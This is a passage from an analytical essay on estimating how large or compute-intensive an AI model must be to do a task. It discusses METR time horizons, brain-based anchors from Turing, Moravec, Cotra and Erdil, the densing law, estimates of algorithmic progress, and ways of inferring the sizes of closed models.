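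That null result only weakly supports using human time as the unit. The uncertainty was wide, and all the tasks are software tasks that a program can score, so they vary little in the ways that might matter most. The researcher still believes that models are much stronger on some kinds of task than others.

Models' horizons differ across kinds of work. In BRIDGE, the best models' 80% horizons were about 66 minutes on machine learning contests, 54 minutes on METR's tasks and 20 minutes on office work. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research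 work are far shorter than METR's trend suggests. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. An hour of human time thus seems to demand more from a model in some kinds of work than in others, so a forecaster would need a separate line for each.

### The shortage of timed long tasks

Forecasts mostly concern long tasks, for which measurements of human time are least reliable. The tasks used to estimate the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra adds that METR had to guess the human time more often for long tasks. Fitting a curve also requires tasks that the model fails. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results barely constrained the upper limit of its time horizon.

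Timing people is expensive. Having two people each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours each requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in another study, the wages alone would cost $480,000. Wages for the same number of tasks that each take a working month would be five times as high.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's test of money as a unit. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. In a public contest to train a small language model faster, people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure includes partial progress, so it doesn't need a pass mark. But it changes with wages and computing prices, which don't affect how large a model must be.

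Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the results. METR lists several ways its tasks differ from real work: a program scores them, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes are seldom penalized. Witkin's conclusion seems too strong when applied to the growth rate, because ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

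The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A forecaster who timed a new task with people that much faster or slower than METR's would get the required compute wrong by a factor of about six. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and equal steps on the scale do not represent equal increases in difficulty.

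## Can brain size supply the parameter count?

People can do most of the tasks that models fail, and the size of the human brain is roughly known. Some forecasters therefore skip measuring difficulty. They reason that a network with resources like a brain's should be able to do what a brain does, so a count of those resources can replace a difficulty score.

### Turing's bits and Moravec's retina

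Turing (1950) made an estimate of this kind for the imitation game, in which a computer answers a judge's written questions and tries to pass for a person. At the time, estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that most of the storage held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game required more than 10^9 bits, half the capacity he gave for the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

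At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, 10^9 bits would fit in about 280 million parameters, and 10^15 bits in about 280 trillion. GPT-2 had five times as many parameters as the lower figure and was nowhere near passing for a person in a long conversation. But Turing had in mind a program written by hand. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people could finish it in fifty years. He suggested that it would be quicker to program a child's mind and then educate it.

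Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared brains with computers by speed. He began with vision tasks and the speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), of the computers that could do them. Tracking a white line took 1 MIPS, following a road took 100, and finding objects in clutter would take 10,000. This is a difficulty scale of a sort, but it went no further than the programs of the time.

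Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one byte per parameter, that would be 100 trillion parameters.

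Moravec found support in Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since a computer ten times slower would have fit just as well if Moravec had assumed that Kasparov could apply only 1/300. His scaling from the retina to the brain is also imprecise. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate that scaled by number of neurons and came to a tenth of the later figure.

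### From a brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) turned the comparison into a full forecast of the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. She considered six hypotheses and gave most weight to a group based on the brain's processing speed.

She began by estimating how much computation the model would do. Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 operations a second, and she raised this to 10^16 for the model because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain.

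Cotra converted computing speed into model size using figures from existing networks, which perform about 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. A model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, and so 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra chose about 30 operations per parameter per second, which puts the centre of her range at 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

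The amount of training data comes from a scaling law, K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters. With the values in one of her worked examples, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

pieces of feedback. The last quantity is the effective horizon length, H, which Epoch AI defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has improved its performance. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every token, so H is about a second or less. If a model learns to run a business and only the annual accounts show how well it did, H could be a year.

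Cotra's formula for training compute multiplies everything together:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. The table works it for two horizon lengths:

| | H = 1 second | H = 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Pieces of feedback | 6.5 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^14 |
| Total experience | 21 million years | 650 trillion years |
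| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.5 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^38 |

These results agree with Cotra's range of medians, from about 10^31 to 10^38. The longer horizon multiplies the compute by 30 million but leaves the parameter count unchanged. Task difficulty therefore enters the forecast through H, which affects training compute but not model size.

Cotra let difficulty affect size in one example, a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, since people need hours to learn a game well. She judged that a bee's brain would be too small and a mouse's large enough, and chose 3 billion parameters. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 operations, which she estimated would cost $200 million. She based the parameter count on a judgment about which animals can learn complicated tricks, and this judgment took the place of a difficulty score.

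### How long is the effective horizon?

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She expected short horizons to be enough for much paid work, including customer service, routine programming and research assistance.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly networks learn. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and it was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that uses language. A transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a learning method by hand, so training would have to produce it. Evolution produced ours by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years. If it takes about a generation to see which of two brains learns better, the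 horizon H could be that long too.

She also gave reasons to expect something shorter. People can reward a good step immediately, as parents praise homework whose benefits come years later. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. The part of a task with slow feedback may also be very simple.

Cotra illustrates the last point with a simulated body that has to learn to move its limbs, with feedback at every step, and also to keep going left, with a reward only after 10,000 steps. Suppose the first skill takes 10,000 parameters and the second takes one. The average horizon, weighted by parameters, is then

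(10,000 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 10,001 ≈ 2 steps

So a task can last a long time and still have a short effective horizon. The same reasoning applies to a model that learns mostly by predicting text and then practises a small number of long tasks, which is roughly how developers train models now.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman measured horizon length in 2023, in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. Some sceptics objected that machine-learning researchers would already be measuring it if it mattered this much. The three researchers trained networks of different sizes on simple video games with computer-generated levels, on a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and on a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. Game scores don't always rise smoothly with size, so they rated each score by the least compute any network in the family needed to reach it.

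Measured this way, performance followed a power law in both network size and amount of play. In the digit task, where Hilton and colleagues could vary the horizon directly, a longer horizon mostly changed the constant in the power law relating the best network size to compute, and hardly changed the exponent. Cotra's formula predicts this, because H only multiplies the amount of data. But a toy task can't show whether the pattern holds for horizons of months.

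If the formula is right, a longer horizon means a smaller model for a fixed compute budget, which is an odd result for anyone forecasting size. Each piece of feedback then takes more compute, so going from one second to one hour makes the largest model that the budget can fully train about 95 times smaller. A task that is harder in this sense needs more experience, and a developer with limited compute would have to use fewer parameters to provide it.

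### Everything a brain can do in one second

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) addresses the narrower question of how large a model must be to match anything a brain can do in one second. It uses the estimate from Carlsmith's 2020 review that the brain performs about 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. At 10 operations per parameter, a network that performs one second's worth of these operations in a single pass has 10^12 to 10^16 parameters.

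The estimate then assumes that evolution and experience have tuned the brain perfectly for the task in question. Developers stop training a model before it is perfectly tuned, because a larger model trained for less time reaches the same loss with less compute. Under the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, such a model must be about 2.1 times as large, so the estimate becomes 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 parameters. A model could do longer tasks by repeating one-second steps, each starting from the results of the last.

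The essay presents this as an upper bound. Most tasks probably use a small fraction of the brain, and networks far smaller than the bound already recognise photographs and choose good moves in Go. But the bound is the same for every one-second task, so a forecaster can't use it to determine which of two tasks needs the larger model.

### Is a brain-sized figure a ceiling or a best guess?

Forecasters often round these figures to about 10^15 parameters, but they disagree about what the number means. Cotra's best guess was 3 × 10^14, the centre of a probability distribution. Karnofsky defends her method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of it.

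In an online discussion of Cotra's report, one reader objected that she had started from a model size and let the scaling law define the ability as whatever a model of that size could do. The reader thought a forecaster should instead name an ability and work out the size it needs. Another participant had shared this worry but came to think that the scaling laws resolved it. Under those laws, extra data can only partly make up for missing parameters, so if the brain makes full use of its roughly 10^15 synapses, some of what it does must need about that many.

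The reply assumes that the brain has had enough experience to make use of its size. Suppose the refitted loss formula applied to brains, and a person learned from 10^11 data points by the age of 30, or about 100 a second. A model with 10^12 parameters could then match one with 10^15 by training on about 1.6 times as much data. On these assumptions, nearly all the synapses would be unnecessary, and the brain-sized figure would be a thousand times too high.

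A person's senses, though, deliver perhaps 10^7 bits a second, or 10^16 over the same period, which would be plenty. The discussion stalled over what counts as one data point. Kaplan and colleagues counted each token, but they could equally have counted each thousand-token passage that a model processes at once. The scaling law would look the same, but the data needed for 10^15 parameters would fall from 10^15 points to 10^12. Nobody knows which unit corresponds to a moment of human experience, so the comparison doesn't show whether the brain is too large for its data.

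The genome suggests an even lower figure. It holds about 750 million bytes, far too few to set each synapse separately, so compact rules must determine much of the brain's structure. One of Cotra's less favoured hypotheses bases the parameter count on the genome. With one parameter per byte, the model would be 400,000 times smaller than her central estimate.

The true requirement could also be higher than 10^15. A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses may still fail if its design or training method is worse than the brain's. Cotra's tenfold adjustment for this was a judgment call. 10^15 is therefore an upper bound only if the developer's methods are at least as good as the brain's.

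### Erdil's case against extending trends

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, makes that condition explicit. He argues that a forecaster should treat the brain as proof that certain resources are enough for any mental task a person can do. He lists four:

- 10^15 operations a second while working
- 10^24 operations of training, since a person lives about 10^9 seconds by the age of 30
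- as much training data as a person takes in
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which a search using far less than 10^45 operations could find

The size limit in the last item comes from the genome, and the limit on the search comes from how much computation evolution could physically have done. In March 2025, Erdil thought that developers had the first three resources for most tasks and lacked only the algorithm. To estimate when they would find it, he assumed that the total compute needed was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what developers had already used, probably 10^26 to 10^30, and 10^45. He expected the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That growth would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a roughly 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halved this to allow for errors in the model.

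Erdil criticizes the habit of extending recent trends. He thinks trends mislead for tasks that AI can't do at all, though he accepts that they often give better forecasts of the rate of progress on tasks it can already do to some extent. As an example, he reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which doesn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics.

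Instead, he would ask how much data exists for a task and how hard it is to get a reward signal, which tells the model whether an attempt succeeded. He would also ask how good people's algorithms for the task are. Evolution has had a very long time to improve sight and movement but hardly any to improve scientific reasoning, so he expects AI to match people at science before it matches them at physical skills. These questions rank tasks by difficulty without relying on current scores, but the ranking has no units.

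None of Erdil's four resources is a parameter count, and deriving one from them gives inconsistent answers. With Cotra's ratio of 30, a speed of 10^15 operations a second implies about 30 trillion parameters. But 10^24 operations of training, at 20 tokens per parameter, would suit a model with about 90 billion parameters. Neither estimate is Erdil's. They differ by a factor of more than 300 because a brain performs far more computation per piece of experience than an efficiently trained language model does.

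### Replacing the brain with a length of text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, developed by Barnett and Besiroglu, compares models with people but doesn't use brain size. It sets an upper bound on the model size needed by using k-performance, the amount of output an expert must see to tell a model from a person. One of their objections to biological anchors was that the method forecasts only human-level AI, so nobody can test it on easier tasks first.

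The bound comes from a standard result on sequential tests. A judge begins with even odds on whether a text is human and updates after each token. Each token of human text shifts an ideal judge's log-odds towards the right answer by the avoidable loss, L − E, on average. A judge who stops at 90% confidence has reached log-odds of ln 9, or 2.20, in the right direction nine times out of ten and in the wrong direction once. The average movement is therefore

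0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76

Dividing this total by the movement per token gives k = 1.76/(L − E), which the slowdown factor then multiplies for human judges.

The derivation assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text, which Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge is only an approximation. Strictly, L − E also measures the evidence in human text. The loss formula doesn't give the evidence in a model's own writing, which is a different quantity. If a model occasionally writes something no person would, it could be caught much sooner than the formula predicts.

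For transformative AI, they put the required length between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens, as 15th and 85th percentiles. The table uses the refitted constants to turn this range and their range for the slowdown into model sizes, which the paper doesn't do. The middle row uses the medians, and the other two combine the extremes:

| Length required | Slowdown | Loss gap needed (L − E) | Parameters |
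|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 tokens | 289 | 0.16 | 65 billion |
| 21,000 tokens | 53 | 0.0045 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 142,000 tokens | 10 | 0.00012 | 6 × 10^19 |

The middle estimate is close to the brain-sized figure, but the range around it is a billionfold, so the agreement means little. At the low end, Chinchilla would already have been large enough. Barnett and Besiroglu had the same problem with compute and adjusted their distribution to account for transformative AI not having arrived.

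They argue that experiments could narrow the range. Volunteers could read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person wrote it, which would measure the slowdown. Researchers could also apply the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go and compare the bound with the compute those games actually took. This would be a better test than any available for the brain-based estimates, but they had not tested the slowdown or the bound when they published in 2023.

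### Beside the models of 2026

Published model sizes are far below all the central estimates. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, is about 450 times smaller than Cotra's 3 × 10^14, and only a third of the lowest figure in the one-second estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their model sizes, but training compute allows a rough estimate. According to Epoch AI figures quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Growth at that rate from about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 in March 2023 gives nearly 2 × 10^27 by October 2026. A model trained with that much compute at 20 tokens per parameter would have about 4 trillion parameters, nearly 80 times fewer than Cotra's figure. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token could be larger.

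Models of roughly this scale complete half of the software tasks that take people many hours, so much skilled work doesn't require a brain-sized network. This fits reading 10^15 as an upper bound. It doesn't refute Cotra's best guess, which was for a model that could transform the economy. She had expected smaller models with short horizons to be useful for programming.

METR's time horizon is how long a task takes a person, while her effective horizon length is the wait for useful feedback in training. The same essay compares the two and argues that the one-second version of her forecast must be wrong, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours without amounting to human-level AI. But a model trained mostly on single tokens can complete a task that takes a person hours, so METR's results don't rule out the one-second version.

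Compute is a fairer test, and by that measure the one-second version could still be right. The essay attributes the main error in Cotra's dates, which centred on the 2050s, to her assumption about how fast training methods improve. She assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure is a threefold gain each year. Six years at Epoch AI's rate would cut the one-second version's 6.5 × 10^30 operations to about 9 × 10^27, roughly five times the estimate for the largest training runs of late 2026.

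## Does the parameter count needed for a task stay fixed?

The parameter count needed for a task changes over time, so a forecast would go out of date even if it used a perfect measure of difficulty. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it does substantially better than GPT-3 on the same MMLU questions, although both models used the same amount of training compute.

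### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this change with a ratio they call capability density:

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, and its density is its effective size divided by its actual size. If a 4-billion-parameter model gets the same score as a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

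Like Bhagia and colleagues, they predicted loss from model size, then score from loss. Their reference models came in six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters. Most scored no better than guessing, so they used larger, fully trained models for the second step. They then reversed both steps to convert any model's score into an effective size, assuming 1 trillion tokens of training text.

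They applied this to 29 open models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the densest models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled about every 95 days. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the later journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months.

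If the size needed for a task falls at the same pace, then after t months it is

N*(t) = N*(0) · 2^(−t/h)

where h is the doubling time of density. With h = 3.5, a year contains 3.4 halvings, so a requirement of 100 billion parameters falls to about 9 billion. In the straight-line rule log10 N* = c + d/s, this means that c falls by about 1 each year. With s = 2, a year of progress makes up for two units of difficulty.

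The formula can't hold for every task. Over three years, it reduces 100 billion parameters to 80 million, which at 3.6 bits each could not store the 10 million invented biographies in the earlier example.

The law also follows the densest model at each date, which is rarely the most capable one. Llama-3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was among the best open models but not among the densest. If new abilities appear first in large models, the law is a better guide to how quickly developers can reproduce a known ability in smaller models than to the size of the first model with a new ability.

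Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some models were trained on data resembling the test questions, which inflates their density. The team also develops MiniCPM, one of the densest models in the study, and trained the reference models on MiniCPM's training text.

### Facts don't shrink like reasoning

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which estimates model sizes from what models remember, also tests the densing law. Its 1,400 factual questions, such as when a little-known museum opened or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on, are divided into seven tiers of obscurity.

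Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, a tenfold increase in size added about 15 percentage points of accuracy. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should gain 15 × log10(2)/3.5, or about 1.3 points a month. The actual gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Even the top of that interval implies a doubling time of about 14 months.

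At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test made up of hard science questions, rose about 2 points a month, compared with 0.03 points on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. However, the SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, and developers reported their own scores on both benchmarks. Some newer models also decline to answer more often, and because the main test gives no credit for a refusal, this could hide a small gain in knowledge.

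A forecaster therefore needs a different h for each part of a task. Suppose a task needs 100 billion parameters for its reasoning and 20 billion for its facts, and the required model size is the larger of the two. A year later the reasoning needs only 9 billion, but the facts still need 20 billion, so the required size has fallen fivefold instead of elevenfold.

### How fast does the training compute fall?

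Most researchers have measured progress in training compute rather than parameters, asking how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability. Using models from 2012 to 2023, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed fell by a factor of about three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree fairly well with this, with halving times of six to eight months.

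Later estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues used the ability scores from their combined benchmarks. At fixed compute, the scores of the leading models rose by 0.297 a year, and with the average value of k, the ability gained per unit of log compute, the annual saving is

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. Across the three Llama generations used to estimate k, the saving ranged from none to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to nine.

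The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from AI. For each level of ability, the analysis draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold saving in compute per year, and an average of the lines using subjective weights gives 60-fold. The estimate therefore changes almost fourfold depending on how the lines are summarised.

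These studies differ in what they count. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from text, while MIRI's also includes gains from later training. MIRI also measures how efficiently developers can match an existing ability, which is easier than reaching it first. Ho and colleagues left out models trained to imitate larger ones.

Small samples make the estimates even less reliable. An Epoch AI essay gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year. The best guess in the essay is a factor of ten a year, with an 80% range from two to fifty.

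There may be no single annual rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the compute saved by better algorithms depends on how much compute the developer uses. A modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older network design, at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The study attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 compute levels, measured on a log scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most of the rest came from the better balance of model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using more compute with a few old ideas, and progress would slow if compute stopped growing. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the results for 2023 models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

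### Why a saving in compute is not a saving in parameters

Training compute depends on both parameters and tokens, so the needed size can fall while the compute rises. In the earlier example of matching Gopher's loss, a model with 10 billion parameters takes almost seven times as much compute to train as one with 20 billion, because the smaller model needs far more text.

If a developer instead keeps 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so cutting compute ninefold cuts the model to a third of its size. The last column of the table applies this rule to a model that needs 100 billion parameters today. None of the sources makes this conversion.

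| Estimate | Saving in compute per year | Parameters needed a year later |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 58 billion |
| Ho and colleagues, most able models | 6 times | 41 billion |
| Ho and colleagues, best training methods | 9 times | 33 billion |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 25 billion |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 13 billion |

All five figures are above the 9 billion that the densing law gives, partly because developers have often trained small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which raises density without saving compute.

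Better algorithms can reduce both the parameters and the training text a model needs, but the relative size of the two reductions is unknown. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a separate rate of improvement for each and found that most of the gain came from using text more efficiently. However, Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this result.

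### What takes the place of parameters

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the growth in density to more and better training text. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama-3, released 14 months later, trained on 15 trillion. By a rough estimate from the refitted loss formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as one with 18 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so the extra text replaces a factor of 2.3 in size. The densing law predicts a factor of 16 over 14 months, which is four doublings. By this estimate, the quantity of text accounts for little more than one of them, and better text, better methods and tuning to the benchmarks must explain the rest.

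**Distillation.** DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation doesn't reliably raise density. Of the distilled or pruned models that Xiao and colleagues checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from, possibly because the others had too little training. Since distillation requires a teacher that already has the ability, it helps little in building the first model with a new ability.

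**Reinforcement learning.** Epoch AI cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that early reasoning models improved on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH by as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. If models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, that much extra compute corresponds to a model about three times larger. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write long chains of thought, so the estimate combines the effects of the training and the extra writing.

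Extended reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has partly stored, but it can't supply one the model never stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. On its factual questions, reasoning added an average of 2.3 points, about as much as making the model 1.4 times larger. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, and it disappeared on the most obscure facts.

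A small model that writes at length also doesn't necessarily use less compute than a larger one. If we ignore the compute used to read earlier text, a 10-billion-parameter model that writes 5,000 tokens uses as much as a 100-billion-parameter model that writes 500. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future measures of density should use compute per answer instead of parameter count.

Tools such as calculators and search engines can remove the need for some parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites work by Mallen and colleagues in which looking up little-known facts succeeded where models failed to recall them. Epoch AI lists an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that individual improvements made after training, such as tool use, usually help as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute.

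### Total and active parameters

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total, but only 22 billion are active on any one token. The compute per token depends on the active parameters, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total. A forecast of parameter count could therefore differ more than tenfold for the same model, depending on whether it counts total or active parameters.

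In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count seems to matter more for remembering facts than the active parameter count. Across 41 such models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41% for active parameters.

But a mixture-of-experts model doesn't always remember as much as a dense model of the same total size, which uses every parameter on every token. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tested how well models predict the next word in 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. He fitted a curve relating accuracy to size on 19 dense models, then applied it to mixture-of-experts models. Six of those have names that give both the total parameter count and the number used per token. For all six, the curve's estimate lies between the two, at 30%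 to 64% of the total. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, performed like a dense model with 90 billion parameters.

There is less evidence on reasoning. In 2024 Jelassi and others added experts while holding the number of active parameters fixed, and found that memorisation kept improving but gains in reasoning levelled off. If that holds for larger models, a forecaster should use total parameters for the factual part of a task and give active parameters more weight for the reasoning part.

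### Sizes that developers keep secret

The sizes of the leading closed models are unpublished, so researchers have had to fit trends in parameter count to open models. Some have tried to estimate those sizes by measuring what information the closed models retain from training.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* fits accuracy to size on 93 open models and uses the fitted line to estimate the sizes of closed models. When each open model was left out of the fit in turn, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and the 90% range was a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The method estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The top of that range is about ten times the bottom, and the densing law predicts a change of about that size in a year, so these estimates are too imprecise to show whether closed models follow the law.

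Refusals also distort the estimates. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were estimated at about 890 billion, 1.3 trillion, 540 billion and 240 billion parameters, respectively. The paper attributes the fall to later versions refusing to answer more questions, not to smaller models.

Nikolić estimates only a lower bound on the closed model's size. His curve predicted the size of every left-out dense model to within a factor of two, so he halves its estimate. He also tests whether the closed model predicts the texts significantly better than each open dense model of known size. He uses the higher of the two results as the final bound. On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, no bound exceeded the true size, but the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of it.

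Nikolić gives a lower bound of 111 billion parameters for GPT-4.1, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates 2.2 trillion. The two don't contradict each other, but a forecaster who needs the size of GPT-4.1 to fit a trend has to choose a value from a twentyfold range.

### Compute, dates or parameters?

Outsiders can estimate training compute from developers' hardware and spending even when model sizes are secret, which is one reason to forecast compute instead. Compute also depends on the amount of training text, so the forecast is less sensitive to how a developer divides the budget between model size and text. But the compute needed for a task also changes over time. After two years, the requirement would be 400 times larger if it fell by a factor of 3 each year than if it fell by a factor of 60.

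Forecasting dates avoids estimating each cause of progress separately, because a trend over time already includes larger models, better methods and longer reasoning. It works only while those causes keep growing at similar rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and that efficiency improves two- to sixfold. Together, these have the same effect as 10 to 30 times more compute each year. If spending on compute slowed, a forecaster who had extended only the trend over time could not adjust for it.

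Parameter count is still the better measure for some questions. It limits how many facts a model can store and affects the cost of every token the model generates. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of GPT-3.5-level output fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop. Density doubling every 3.3 months would account for a 67-fold drop, and the researchers attribute much of the difference to better software for running models.

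Size also determines what fits on a phone or laptop. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) follows the best open model that could run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, rose from 10 to 47.

Some of that gain may have come from fitting more parameters into the same memory. At 16 bits per parameter, 128 gigabytes can hold at most 64 billion parameters, but at two bits, roughly the precision used for much of the 2026 model, it can hold 512 billion. Small devices are limited by the number of bits they can hold, so a forecast in parameters must also state the precision. But a parameter stored in two bits cannot hold the 3.6 bits of information per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured.

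## Why is there no agreed definition of task difficulty?

Even if training methods stopped improving, forecasters would still disagree about how hard a task is, because the many definitions of difficulty make different assumptions about the solver, the wording, which resource is scarce, the range of cases and the success rate. Changing any of these can change a task's rank. In computational complexity theory, as Moore explains in *Gardens of Forking Paths*, a problem is easy if some algorithm solves it efficiently and hard if the only way to solve it is to search a vast number of possible solutions. Everitt and Hutter offer a formal definition, based on information theory, for a broad class of optimization problems, which ask for the best of many options.

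### How the same task changes rank

In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could easily play checkers as well as an adult but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. A toddler finds it easier to cross a cluttered room than to play checkers, while the reverse was true for the computers of the time. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. The long evolution of sight and movement, which Erdil also stressed, may explain it. Because the two rankings are opposite, a single difficulty number for each task cannot produce both.

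Difficulty also depends on what the solver has already seen. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) discuss a SWE-bench Verified task that calls for a repair to Django, a widely used web framework. OpenAI had cited the task in an audit as a case of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen the solution in training. AI agents succeeded at it 72% of the time, and it proved easier than its description suggested. A model that had never seen the solution would presumably find it harder.

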